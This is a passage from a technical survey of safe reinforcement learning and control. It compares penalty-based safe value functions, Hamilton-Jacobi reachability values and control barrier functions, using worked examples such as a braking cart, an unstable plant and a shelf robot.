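Bounded failure times are also not always necessary. Let the plant's reward be |x|, so that being farther out pays slightly more. A plant that stays at x = 1 forever earns τ. Leaving by ε and resisting as hard as possible changes the total as follows (direct calculation):

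- With τ = 2, by −2ε − p√ε. This is negative for every ε, so the value function is safe even with no penalty at all.
- With τ = 0.5, by ε − (1.5 + p)ε². This is positive for small ε, so no finite penalty is enough.

The outcome depends on how quickly the discounted penalty for failure shrinks near the boundary. The extra reward shrinks in proportion to ε, while the penalty shrinks as ε^(1/τ). With τ = 2, the penalty shrinks more slowly than the reward and always outweighs it, but with τ = 0.5 it shrinks faster. The threshold is τ = 1, where the discount rate equals the rate at which deviations grow.

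The same exponent appears in a general theorem in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024). The theorem assumes a fixed controller, a Lipschitz reward, and trajectories whose separation grows by a factor of at most L per unit of time. If L exceeds 1/γ, values at two states a distance ε apart differ by at most a constant times ε^β, where β = ln(1/γ)/ln L. For the plant, L = e and γ = e^(−1/τ), so β = 1/τ. The theorem does not involve a failure set, but it explains why such value functions can be very steep without jumping.

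Massiani and colleagues leave open what condition should replace the zeroth-order one when the value function has no jump, but they expect it to involve slopes. The plant supports this expectation, since for the reward |x| the outcome depends on how steeply the value falls just outside the kernel.

### Lipschitz dynamics and the braking cart

Massiani and colleagues state in a remark on their theorem that both the zeroth-order condition and the bound on failure times require dynamics that are not Lipschitz. The shelf robot has such dynamics because its velocity jumps at the ledge, but the braking cart does not.

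The remark is too strong, because the cart's dynamics are Lipschitz, yet an unviable cart approaching at speed |v| always crosses the wall within |v| time units. If the speed can't exceed some limit, that limit is a valid T_f. Counting speeding as a failure too would enforce the limit without changing the dynamics. With a speed limit of 2, τ = 2 and rewards between 0 and 1, every penalty above 3.44 produces an SVF (direct calculation).

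The two systems differ in their penalized values. The table shows these values for zero reward, p = 100 and τ = 2. Each system starts slightly outside its kernel, the cart at v = −2 and the plant on the kernel's right-hand side (direct calculation).

| Distance outside the kernel | Cart | Plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | −36.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.001 | −37.6 | −3.2 |
| 0.1 | −46.0 | −31.6 |

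The cart's value drops by 36.8 at the boundary, and the plant's value slides down continuously from zero.

A short argument explains when each case occurs. Suppose that a state on the edge of the kernel has a safe trajectory that always stays at least a distance d from the failure set, and that there are unviable states arbitrarily close to it. From an unviable state a distance ε away, the controller can apply the same inputs as on the safe trajectory. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, the two trajectories separate no faster than εe^(Lt), so failure takes at least ln(d/ε)/L. This bound grows without limit as ε shrinks (direct calculation).

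With Lipschitz dynamics, failure times can be bounded only if every safe trajectory from the kernel's edge comes arbitrarily close to failure. The cart meets this requirement because a cart on the curved edge can stay safe only by braking to a stop exactly at the wall. If it starts slightly closer, it crashes. The plant at x = 1 stays a full unit away from failure, so nearby states outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail.

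Mathematicians have long known about such jumps. *On the Continuity of Stochastic Exit Time Control Problems* (Bayraktar, Song and Yang, 2009) discusses the "tangency problem", in which two arbitrarily close trajectories leave a region at very different times because one touches the boundary and the other just misses it. In the paper's example, a point moves along a line with velocity −2(s − 1) at time s, and its score is the time until it first leaves the open interval (−1, 1), capped at 2. Starting from 0 at time 0, the point reaches 1 at time 1 and so leaves the interval. Starting from −0.001, it turns back just short of 1 and stays inside past time 2. The score therefore jumps from 1 to 2, even though the dynamics are Lipschitz.

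The remark cites Bardi and Capuzzo-Dolcetta's (1997) textbook on viscosity solutions as support. One chapter, *Discontinuous viscosity solutions and applications*, extends the theory to discontinuous solutions, partly because many optimal control problems have discontinuous value functions. *On the structure of the value function of optimal exit time problems* (2024) notes that value functions can also jump along the edge of the set where a run ends, unless the final cost varies slowly enough from place to place.

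The theorem about the threshold still holds, because it assumes only bounded failure times and does not depend on the remark. If anything, the cart example widens the theorem's scope, because many vehicles also fail by being unable to stop in time.

### Exact penalties and related theorems

In optimization, a penalty is *exact* if, at some finite weight, the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one. Many penalties are not exact. Suppose the task is to maximize x subject to x ≤ 0. If the penalty for positive x is px², the best choice is x = 1/(2p), which breaks the constraint however large p is. If the penalty is px, the best choice is exactly 0 for every p above 1.

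*CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, states that smooth penalties typically have to grow without limit to be exact, and that only certain nonsmooth ones are exact at a finite size. *Viability of Future Actions* describes the discounted risk as an exact penalty. This risk is not smooth, since under bounded failure times it jumps from 0 to at least e^(−T_f/τ) as soon as a controller becomes unsafe. In the plant this jump disappears, and with a reward of 1 outside the kernel the penalty behaves like px², so increasing p shrinks the violation but never eliminates it. *Viability of Future Actions* also shows that exactness is lost when the objective includes a bonus for random actions.

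Other groups have proved similar theorems. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, also assume that every doomed state leads to failure within a fixed number of steps, H*. They charge a cost C at every step after a failure, forever, and prove that optimal controllers take only safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H*) − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, C must exceed 0.106. Over an infinite future, that adds up to a discounted total of 10.6 (direct calculation). Their motivating example is a car that may hit a pedestrian, and they bound the look-ahead by the time the car takes to stop, just as for the cart.

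Thomas and colleagues also extend the result to learned models of the dynamics. Their model predicts a set of possible next states, and they score each action by the worst of these. If the set always contains the true next state and some action scores at least as well as receiving the lowest reward forever, the best-scoring action is safe. They tested an algorithm based on this idea on four simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid) and reported fewer safety violations than competing methods at similar performance. The algorithm averages over several models because they found using the worst case too cautious, so the experiments support the penalty as a practical tool but do not test the guarantee.

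With random dynamics, it may be impossible to avoid failure with certainty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore define a safe controller as one that minimizes the probability of failure. Their setting has no discounting, and every run ends in either a goal or a failure. They prove that a penalty above

(R_max − R_min)·D/C

is enough, provided that it is also worse than the lowest ordinary reward. D is the longest expected time that any controller under consideration takes to finish, and C measures how much the choice of controller affects the chance of ending safely. If D is 10 steps, C is 0.1 and rewards range from −1 to 0, the penalty must exceed 100. D plays a role similar to that of T_f, but without discounting the threshold grows in proportion to it and not exponentially.

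They also claim in their theorem that any smaller penalty produces unsafe controllers. This can't be true for every task, because no extra penalty is needed when the fastest way to finish is also safe. The claim is better read as a limit on what a single penalty can guarantee across all reward functions.

Several papers try to reduce the exponential factor by applying the penalty earlier. According to *Viability of Future Actions*, a penalty applied only at failure must grow exponentially with the length of the longest path through unviable states, and penalizing those states sooner can reduce the penalty required. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) subtracts from the reward a multiple of the predicted probability that an action leads to an unsafe state, and derives a lower bound on the multiple. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective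 Policy Optimization* (2024) derives a similar condition for a learned function that estimates the danger of each action. Both methods depend on the quality of their predictions, while a penalty applied only at failure needs no prediction.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) changes the reward so that an ordinary learning algorithm will find the best safe controller, and adds a check on the result. If the optimal value under the new reward is at least zero, the optimal controller is guaranteed to be safe.

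*The Weakest Link* (2026) avoids the threshold by letting the penalty go to infinity. It considers language models that must keep the cost of their reasoning below a cap in the worst case. If some policy stays below the cap and has a finite return, the policy that is optimal in the limit of infinite penalty exceeds the cap with probability zero. This result requires no bound on failure times, but it gives no penalty size that is enough in an actual training run.

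In practice, setting the penalty above the threshold has drawbacks. In a simple gridworld with a lava pit, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slowed learning, so they estimate a suitable penalty during training from the highest and lowest values seen so far. *CSPO* warns that large penalties make the learning signal noisier and can produce overly cautious behavior. Massiani and colleagues recommend the smallest sufficient penalty for similar numerical reasons.

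They also point out that their proof may not extend to neural networks, because it relies on the values inside the kernel being independent of the values outside it. A network uses the same parameters for both, so a drop in value outside the kernel can also distort the values inside. Whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case is an open question.

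## Whether the four frameworks pick out the same set, and what their values measure

The HJ value identifies the viability kernel exactly, and so does a safe value function that meets the zeroth-order condition. A control barrier function certifies a set inside the kernel, sometimes a much smaller one. Two functions that identify the same set can differ in almost every other respect, including how they rank states from which failure is unavoidable. A function that identifies the set may also not be a valid control barrier function.

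### How the sets are related

Let K be the viability kernel, V∞ the HJ value with no time limit, C the certified set of a CBF, and V_p a safe value function that meets the zeroth-order condition. For a suitable threshold c,

C ⊆ K = {x : V∞(x) ≥ 0} = {x : V_p(x) ≥ c}.

The inclusion holds because K is the largest control invariant set inside the constraint set.

If x is viable, some control keeps the margin at or above zero forever, so the HJ value V∞(x) is at least zero. Conversely, if V∞(x) ≥ 0 and a best control exists, that control keeps the margin at or above zero, so x is viable. Without a best control, a state could have controls whose lowest margins are −0.1, −0.01 and so on, but none that keeps the margin at or above zero. Choi and colleagues (2021) rule this out over finite horizons by assuming that the control and the disturbance each range over a compact, convex set.

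The equality also relies on the open convention, in which a margin of zero is still allowed. In the uncontrolled system x' = −x with margin x, every trajectory that starts at a positive x approaches zero without reaching it, so V∞ = 0 at all positive states. If x = 0 counts as failure, the positive states are safe and x = 0 is not, even though V∞ is also 0 there (direct calculation).

How much of the kernel a CBF certifies depends on the function chosen. For the cart, x − v²/2 certifies every viable state, while x − v² certifies about 85% of the viable states within 5 units of the wall and with approach speeds up to 2, measured by area in the plane of x and v (direct calculation).

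For some kernels, no ordinary CBF can certify every state. If the cart moves between walls at x = 0 and x = 8, the kernel has a sharp corner at x = 8, v = −4, where the cart leaves one wall at the highest speed from which it can still stop at the other. If a CBF is continuously differentiable and has a nonzero gradient on its zero level, the set it certifies has a smooth boundary, so that set must leave out part of the kernel. Choi and colleagues give this as one reason why the largest control invariant set may not correspond to any CBF.

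With disturbances, the discriminating kernel replaces K, apart from the complications at a value of exactly zero. Massiani and colleagues prove their results only for deterministic systems, but they expect the results to extend to systems with disturbances if the discriminating kernel is not empty.

### Choosing a threshold for a safe value function

Any threshold in the gap that the zeroth-order condition requires will identify the kernel. In continuous time, the admissible thresholds are

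sup of V_p over unviable states < c ≤ inf of V over viable states.

Raising the penalty widens the range of allowed thresholds by moving its lower end down. For the robot on the shelf, with a fall lasting 1 time unit, a penalty of 5 allows thresholds from just above −1.21 up to −0.993. With a penalty of 10, the range starts just above −3.05 (direct calculation).

A threshold of 0 can misclassify viable states as unsafe. The shelf robot's value is negative everywhere except at the far end, so a threshold of 0 would classify only that position as safe. For the satellite with a reward that penalizes thrust and speed, only thresholds from −4.54 to −4.53 work. But if no reward is negative, viable states cannot have negative values, so a threshold of 0 works once the failure penalty is large enough to make the value of every unviable state negative.

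The simplest choice is to set every reward to zero, which removes the task. Then V_p is 0 in the kernel and −p·e^(−t/τ) outside it, where t is the longest time the controller can delay failure. Any positive penalty therefore separates the kernel from the states outside it, with a threshold of 0. The satellite's gap of 0.0054 at a penalty of 1 corresponds to a failure about ten one-second steps away (direct calculation).

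A threshold of 0 also works for the unstable plant, although its zero-reward value violates the zeroth-order condition. For 1 < |x| < 2 the value is −p(|x| − 1)^(1/τ), which is negative but approaches zero at the kernel's edge, so there is no gap to absorb numerical errors. If p = 1 and the designer lowers the threshold to −0.01 to allow for such errors, the identified set extends beyond the kernel on each side by 0.1 for τ = 0.5, 0.01 for τ = 1, and 0.0001 for τ = 2 (direct calculation).

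In discrete time, the zeroth-order condition has extra reward terms, so it can hold even if some unviable state has a higher value than some viable one. Massiani and colleagues give a general formula for this case, but it refers to the inputs that lead into the kernel, so it is hard to use without already knowing the kernel. They point out that if failure times are bounded, a larger penalty separates the values of viable states from those of unviable ones, and the simple threshold then works.

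*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward of 1 for every step until failure. A viable state then has value 1/(1 − γ), and a state that fails after k steps has value (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). Subtracting 1/(1 − γ) from both gives the values of the zero-reward problem with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), so the two problems are equivalent.

They assume, as Massiani and colleagues do, that every unviable state fails within a fixed number of steps. If that number is 10 and γ = 0.99, viable states have value 100 and unviable ones at most 9.6. Some threshold would still identify the kernel if the learned values were wrong by up to 45 in every state (direct calculation from their theorem). The gap between viable and unviable values is about 90% of the penalty in this example but only 0.5% for the satellite, mainly because the satellite example uses γ = 0.6.

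Learned values can still be badly wrong, since nothing guarantees such an error bound. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network for two million steps to balance a pole on a moving cart. With standard training, the controller scored 493 on average out of a maximum of 500, but its value function met the conditions for a discrete-time CBF at only 48% of sampled states. Limiting the network's output to the possible range of values raised this to 75%. A good score therefore does not show that the value function identifies the safe set. Each run ends at the first failure, so the training data include few failed states.

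### What other thresholds mean

Thresholds other than the correct one also pick out sets, and these sets reveal what each function measures.

For the HJ value, the states with V∞ ≥ c are those from which the margin can stay at or above c forever. They form the viability kernel of that constraint, so each such set is control invariant. The constraint is stricter than the original when c > 0 and looser when c < 0. For the cart, V∞ ≥ 0.5 means it can stop half a unit before the wall, and V∞ ≥ −0.5 means it could stop in time if the wall were half a unit farther away.

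For the zero-reward SVF, lowering the threshold instead shortens the time for which a state must be able to avoid failure. The states with V_p ≥ −p·e^(−T/τ) are those that can avoid failure for at least T time units. In the plant, these sets shrink towards [−1, 1] as T grows but never reach it.

Massiani and colleagues warn that raising the threshold of an SVF with a task reward may give a subset of the kernel that is not control invariant. The cart provides an example. Suppose that τ = 1, the cart earns 1 per time unit while x is between 9 and 11, and exceeding speed 10 also counts as failure. Any penalty above about 22,000 then gives an SVF.

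A cart at x = 9 moving away from the wall at speed 10 can earn at least 0.18 by coasting through the reward zone, so it belongs to the set V_p ≥ 0.1. But it cannot stop in the zone. It leaves at a speed of at least 9.8 and needs at least 19.6 time units to come back, by which time discounting has reduced any further reward to almost nothing. Every control therefore takes the cart out of the set, although it never comes near failure (direct calculation).

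The higher superlevel sets of a CBF need not be control invariant, because the barrier inequality allows h to decrease in the interior of the safe set. In the example from Lin and colleagues, the control is too weak to stop the outward drift at x = 0.7, so [−0.7, 0.7] is not control invariant even though [−1, 1] is.

### Depth of failure and time to failure

The HJ value measures how deep into the failure set the system will go. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as the worst constraint violation along the trajectory, or the closest approach to the constraint's boundary if there is no violation. The paper's sign convention is the reverse of the one used here. The zero-reward SVF measures how soon the system fails.

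At x = 1.5 and v = −2, the cart has an HJ value of −0.5 and crashes after 1 time unit even under full braking. With p = τ = 1, the zero-reward SVF is therefore −e^(−1), or about −0.37.

If the cart hits the wall at speed w under full braking, its HJ value is −w²/2, so the value's depth below zero is the kinetic energy of the crash per unit of mass. The HJ value and the SVF can rank states from which a crash is unavoidable in opposite orders. Under full braking, a cart at x = 0.1 with v = −1 hits the wall after 0.11 time units at speed 0.89, and one at x = 12 with v = −5 hits it after 4 time units at speed 1. The HJ value is higher for the first cart (−0.4 against −0.5), but the SVF is far higher for the second (−0.02 against −0.90) (direct calculation).

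The HJ value can measure the depth of a failure only because the calculation lets trajectories continue afterward. If the cart froze at the wall, every crash would give a lowest margin of 0, the same as stopping exactly at the wall. The SVF depends only on when failure occurs, so it works with absorbing failures.

The two functions also differ on safe states, where the HJ value still measures how much room remains but the zero-reward SVF is 0 throughout the kernel. With a task reward, the SVF ranks safe states by how well they serve the task, which may be unrelated to their distance from danger. The shelf robot, for example, gets its highest value at the far end because its goal is there.

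### Which value jumps at the boundary

The next table compares the two values at the edge of each kernel and just outside it. The cart has v = −2, and the SVF has zero reward and p = τ = 1. The plant's margin is 2 − |x|, cut off at −1 to keep the HJ value finite (direct calculation).

| State | HJ value | Time to failure | Zero-reward SVF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart, x = 2 | 0 | never | 0 |
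| Cart, x = 1.99 | −0.01 | 1.86 | −0.16 |
| Cart, x = 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.37 |
| Plant, x = 1 | 1 | never | 0 |
| Plant, x = 1.01 | −1 | 4.61 | −0.01 |
| Plant, x = 1.5 | −1 | 0.69 | −0.50 |

As in the earlier comparison with p = 100, the SVF jumps for the cart and is continuous for the plant. The HJ value is instead continuous for the cart and jumps from 1 to −1 for the plant.

This follows from the kernels at other failure thresholds. If the wall moves slightly, the cart's kernel changes slightly, so its HJ value changes gradually. The plant's kernel stays at [−1, 1] for every failure threshold beyond |x| = 1, so no state has an HJ value between −1 and 1.

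The reverse is true for deadlines. A cart at v = −2 that can avoid the wall for more than 2 time units can avoid it forever, so no SVF values lie between −e^(−2) and 0 at that velocity. In the plant, every longer deadline rules out a few more states, and the values approach 0 continuously.

A jump in value at the kernel's boundary makes the kernel easier to identify from approximate values. For the plant, an HJ value with errors below 1 still has the right sign everywhere. For the cart, an error of 0.1 in the HJ value can move the computed boundary by 0.1, whereas the SVF has a gap between its values inside and outside the kernel. But the HJ value jumps only when there is no time limit. Over a horizon T, the plant's value at x = 1 + ε, just outside the kernel, is 1 − ε·e^T until it reaches the cutoff. This value is continuous, but when T = 5 it falls by about 148 per unit of x (direct calculation).

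### When an HJ value is a control barrier function

An HJ value seems to be an ideal barrier function. Wherever V∞ has a gradient, some control keeps it from decreasing, so it satisfies the barrier inequality for every α, as Choi and colleagues noted in 2021. They concluded that if V∞ is differentiable in the kernel, it is a CBF that certifies the whole kernel.

The plant shows why differentiability inside the kernel is not enough. With margin 4 − x², again cut off at −1, V∞ equals 4 − x² on [−1, 1]. It is smooth there but equals 3, not 0, at the ends of the interval. With α(h) = h, the barrier inequality at x = 1 therefore allows V∞ to fall at any rate up to 3. Under u = 0 it falls at rate 2, so a filter would let the plant drift out of the kernel, after which failure is certain (direct calculation).

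This doesn't formally contradict the 2021 paper, whose definition requires a CBF to be continuously differentiable on the whole state space. The plant's value jumps at the kernel's boundary, so it isn't a CBF under that definition. Choi and colleagues later listed such discontinuities among the reasons this HJ value is not a CBF in general.

V∞ is a CBF if it meets three conditions:

- It is continuously differentiable on a region that contains the kernel and its surroundings.
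- It is positive in the kernel's interior.
- Its gradient is nonzero on the boundary.

Under the first condition, V∞ must be zero on the kernel's boundary, because V∞ is nonnegative in the kernel and negative just outside. The cart's value meets all three conditions. The system x' = −x fails the second condition because its value is zero at every safe state.

For the plant, subtracting 3 from V∞ fixes the problem, because the result inside the kernel is 1 − x², which is a CBF. Subtracting the boundary value also works for any value function that is constant along the kernel's boundary, higher inside, and continuously differentiable in the kernel with a nonzero gradient at the boundary.

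Kinks are another obstacle, which Mestres and Cortés remove by smoothing in their proof. They replace the lowest value along each trajectory of a safe controller with a smooth function that differs from it by less than half that value, so the smooth function remains positive inside the set. They then apply a second function that is extremely flat at zero, which removes any kinks at the boundary.

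The resulting CBF has zero gradient on the boundary, so the usual invariance theorem does not apply. Mestres and Cortés rely on a variant that drops the gradient condition but restricts α. Any smooth α satisfies this restriction. The α for the plant's earlier false certificate, (2.25 − x²)³, violates it because its slope at zero is infinite.

### A gap in the conversion of safe value functions

Massiani and colleagues propose a similar conversion for SVFs in their Proposition 3. They assume that V_p meets the zeroth-order condition, that the kernel is compact, and that V_p is continuously differentiable on the kernel with a nonzero gradient on its boundary. They then state that V_p − c, restricted to the kernel, is a CBF for every admissible threshold c.

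The claim is false as stated. Suppose a robot on a shelf from x = 0 to x = 1 has dynamics x' = u, with |u| ≤ 1, and can fall off either edge. A fall lasts 1 time unit and ends in failure. The reward per time unit is x − 2 on the shelf, but 0 at the right edge and during a fall. With τ = 1, the best safe behavior is to drive to the right edge and stop there, for a total of x − 1.

With a penalty of 6, a falling robot has a value of at most −6/e, or −2.21. The lowest value on the shelf is −1, so V_p meets the zeroth-order condition, and the admissible thresholds run from just above −2.21 up to −1. The other assumptions hold too. With c = −1, the proposed barrier function is

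h = V_p + 1 = x.

The barrier inequality is u ≥ −α(x). The input u = 1 satisfies it everywhere on the shelf, including at x = 1, so a robot that obeys it can drive off the right edge at full speed while h increases. With c = −2, h becomes x + 1, and for α(h) = h the robot can also drive off the left edge (direct calculation).

The proof relies on the converse theorem for compact sets, as stated in the survey by Ames and colleagues. The survey defines the set so that h is zero on its whole boundary, and Mestres and Cortés make this assumption explicit when they restate the theorem. In the shelf example, h is zero only at the left edge, so the assumption fails. Restricting V_p to the kernel makes this problem easy to miss, because it removes the jump between safe states and falling ones.

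The error invalidates the use of V_p − c as a barrier function for filtering some other controller. It does not affect the theorem about penalties, and the optimal controllers of V_p still stop at the right edge.

### What repairs the claim

The missing assumption is that V_p is constant on the kernel's boundary and higher in the interior. Setting c to the boundary value then makes h zero on the boundary and positive inside, as the converse theorem requires. This is the highest admissible threshold, and no lower one works, because h would then be positive on the boundary and the system might be able to leave the kernel while satisfying the inequality.

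A different reward gives the shelf robot such a value function. Let y be its distance from the middle of the shelf, and let the reward on the shelf be −y² − 2y. The best behavior is now to drive to the middle and stay there, which gives V_p = −y². This equals −1/4 at both edges. With c = −1/4,

h = 1/4 − y² = x(1 − x),

which is a valid CBF. At the right edge the inequality becomes −u ≥ 0, and at the left edge u ≥ 0, so it blocks both exits (direct calculation).

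Few practical tasks are likely to produce a value that is constant along the entire boundary. The zero-reward SVF is constant there, but it is also constant inside, so its gradient is zero and the barrier inequality allows every input. A designer can use V_p only to identify the kernel, then choose another function that is zero on the kernel's boundary and positive inside. The new function is a CBF if it and the kernel meet the other conditions of the converse theorem.

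In discrete time, the original idea works without a constant boundary value. The definition that Tan and colleagues use requires h to be negative at failure states. Wherever h(x) ≥ 0, some input must also lead to a next state with

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − a)·h(x),

for a fixed number a with 0 < a ≤ 1. The right-hand side is never negative, so the next state must also have h ≥ 0. If V_p − c identifies the kernel, it satisfies this condition with a = 1, because every viable state has an input that leads to another viable state. Smaller values of a also work in the setting of Tan and colleagues, where the value is constant over all viable states.

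On the two-edged shelf, if the robot holds each input for 0.1 time units, u = 1 takes it from x = 1 to x = 1.1, where it is falling and V_p + 1 is −1.44. The discrete-time condition therefore forbids this input (direct calculation). This condition compares values of V_p on both sides of the jump, while the continuous-time inequality uses only the slope of V_p inside the kernel.

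## How discounting connects the frameworks

Papers on reinforcement learning, HJ reachability and control barrier functions all use the letter γ, but for different purposes. In a safe value function, γ is the discount per time step, which sets the task's effective time horizon and affects the penalty threshold. In HJ reachability, it is a discount that makes the computation converge. In the barrier inequality h' ≥ −γh, it limits how fast the barrier function h may fall relative to its current value. All three uses multiply a quantity at time t by an exponential weight, which shrinks with time in the first two and grows with time in the barrier inequality.

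Below, λ stands for a discount rate (λ = 1/τ), q = e^(−λΔt) for the discount factor over one time step Δt, and γ only for the rate in the barrier inequality.

### One equation with an adjustable weight

Suppose that a trajectory's score is its lowest weighted margin, and let

V_c(x, T) = max over u of min_{0≤t≤T} e^(ct)·g(x(t)).

A negative c discounts later margins, a positive c gives them more weight (anti-discounting), and c = 0 gives the ordinary HJ value. Because the weight is always positive, it cannot change the sign of a margin, so over a finite horizon V_c is nonnegative at the same states for every c.

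The dynamic programming principle needs only one change. After a time h the clock starts again from zero, so the value at x(h) needs a factor of e^(ch), which for short h is about 1 + ch. Repeating the earlier derivation, with a disturbance included, gives

0 = min{ g − V_c, max_u min_d ∇V_c·f − ∂V_c/∂T + c·V_c }.

The weight adds only the term c·V_c. If c = γ and the value no longer depends on T, the rate term requires ∇V·f ≥ −γV under the best control, which is the barrier inequality. If c = −λ, the rate term requires ∇V·f ≥ λV, so a positive value would have to grow. An ordinary discounted sum of rewards has the same kind of term, −V/τ. Where the plant or cart is still running, a safe value function satisfies max_u (r + ∇V·f) − V/τ = 0.

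### The discounted HJ value

With c = −λ and no time limit, the value becomes

V_λ(x) = max over u of inf_{t≥0} e^(−λt)·g(x(t)).

If the margin is bounded, the weighted margin tends to zero along every trajectory, so V_λ cannot be positive. From a viable state, some control keeps the margin at or above zero forever, so V_λ is exactly 0. From an unviable state, every control eventually makes the margin negative, so V_λ is negative if a best control exists. Like a safe value function with zero reward, V_λ is 0 on the whole kernel and negative outside it, so it identifies the kernel exactly at any discount rate.

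The next table adds V_λ to the earlier comparison, with λ = 1. The cart has v = −2 and margin x, cut off at ±10. The plant's margin is 2 − |x|, cut off below at −1 (direct calculation).

| State | HJ value | Zero-reward SVF | Discounted HJ value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart, x = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cart, x = 1.99 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.001 |
| Cart, x = 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.37 | −0.085 |
| Plant, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
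| Plant, x = 1.01 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Plant, x = 1.5 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

Each of the other two values jumps at the kernel's edge in one of the systems, but the discounted HJ value is continuous in both. It multiplies the depth of the failure by a discount for the delay, so it approaches zero if the depth vanishes or the delay grows without limit. When they start just outside the kernel, the cart soon overshoots the wall, but only barely, and the plant fails badly, but only after a very long time.

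The discounted value V_λ is continuous if the margin is bounded and continuous and the dynamics are Lipschitz. If the margin's absolute value is at most M, ignoring everything after time T changes V_λ by at most 2M·e^(−λT). V_λ is therefore the uniform limit of finite-horizon values, which are continuous.

This continuity makes the boundary harder to locate from approximate values. If a designer lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.01 to allow for numerical errors, the identified set includes carts that are 0.07 too close to the wall at v = −2 and 0.98 too close at v = −5 (direct calculation). The error is larger at v = −5 because those carts crash later, so the crash is discounted more.

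Like the zero-reward SVF, the value is constant inside the kernel. Choi et al. (2023) point out that a filter therefore cannot use the value to restrict a controller's inputs there.

### Why discounting makes the computation converge

A solver finds an infinite-horizon value by repeating an update. Without discounting, the update is

V(x) ← min{ g(x), max_u V(x_next) }.

*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) notes that this update leaves any constant function below the lowest margin unchanged. The result therefore depends on the starting guess, and the solver has to start from V = g, as it did to avoid the cart's false solutions.

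With discounting, the update becomes V(x) ← min{ g(x), q·max_u V(x_next) }. Suppose two guesses for V differ by at most δ at every state. Their maxima over u also differ by at most δ, and multiplying by q reduces this bound to qδ. Taking the minimum with the same g(x) cannot increase the difference, so the updated guesses differ by at most qδ. This makes the update a *contraction*, which means it has exactly one solution and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. With q = 0.99, reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 688 updates, since 0.99^688 < 0.001.

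A solver can therefore start from the solution for a coarser grid or a slightly different system, and reinforcement learning algorithms can start from an arbitrary network. Akametalu and colleagues tested this on a double integrator with a 161 × 161 grid and found that starting from zero everywhere gave the same answer as the usual starting guess to within 0.0003.

Contraction also justifies *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating a fixed controller and improving it. In the same tests with 500 possible inputs, policy iteration took 9.8 seconds without the time to build its transition matrices and 326 seconds with it. Repeated updates took 65 seconds.

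### Where a discounted value can mislead

Akametalu and colleagues do not discount the margin itself. Discounting should make distant events matter less, but it shrinks a large positive margin and so makes it more likely to be the minimum. They first subtract an upper bound L on the margin, which makes every number nonpositive, then discount, and finally add L back:

Z(x) = L + max over u of inf_{t≥0} e^(−λt)·(g(x(t)) − L).

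This value still varies inside the kernel, but it no longer identifies the kernel exactly. It is never lower than the ordinary HJ value, so thresholding it at zero can classify unviable states as safe. For the cart with L = 5 and λ = 0.1, the value on the kernel's edge is 0.36 at v = −1 and 0.80 at v = −2, so no single threshold gives the correct edge at both speeds. With a threshold of 0, a cart with v = −2 is classified as safe from x = 1.07 upward, although a cart starting at x = 1.07 would hit the wall at speed 1.36 even under full braking (direct calculation).

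They also give a conservative threshold. If the worst moment always comes within a time t̄, every state with Z > L(1 − e^(−λt̄)) is safe. For carts with speeds up to 2, this threshold is 0.91. It requires a distance of 2.12 at v = −2, where 2 is enough, and 1.07 at v = −1, where 0.5 is enough (direct calculation). A smaller λ brings both thresholds closer to the true boundary but slows convergence.

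### The safety Bellman equation

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, adapted reinforcement learning to HJ safety problems. Their *discounted safety Bellman equation* is

V(x) = (1 − q)·g(x) + q·min{ g(x), max_u V(x_next) }.

A *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) explain the discount as a chance of stopping. With probability 1 − q the run ends now and only the present margin counts, and with probability q it continues. The update is a contraction for the same reason as before, because the added term (1 − q)·g(x) is the same for both guesses. This discount pulls the value only towards the present margin, whereas the discount in Z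 pulls it towards the largest margin L.

The resulting safe set is generally exact only in the limit as q approaches 1. At any smaller q the value is at least as high as the undiscounted one, so every viable state passes, but some unviable states may pass too. The coarse cart from the viability section shows how this happens. Let its margin be x, and let it continue past the wall. From x = 2 and v = −2, full braking takes it to 0 and then to −1, where it stops. Working backwards gives

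V = 2(1 − q) − q².

This is positive for q below 0.732, so the equation classifies a state that is certain to crash as safe. The state x = 5, v = −3 takes longer to fail and is classified correctly only when q is above about 0.895. With q = 0.9, the equation classifies all 28 states correctly, although x = 5, v = −3 has a value of only −0.049 (direct calculation).

On any finite grid with finitely many inputs, some q below 1 makes the discounted value negative at every unviable state, because there are finitely many such states and each has a negative undiscounted value. With a continuous range of states, there may be no such q. A cart on the kernel's edge at x = 2, v = −2 has a value of at least 2(1 − q), which is positive, and by continuity some unviable states next to it also have positive values (direct calculation). The plant's penalty threshold showed the same difference between finite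 grids and continuous states.

Hsu and colleagues extend the equation to *reach-avoid* problems, in which the system must reach a target without failing first. Discounting is conservative here because a run that stops early counts as a miss unless the system is already at the target, whereas in the pure safety problem it counts as a success if the system has not failed yet. They prove that the discounted reach-avoid set never contains a state from which the task is impossible, and that under mild conditions it approaches the true set as q approaches 1.

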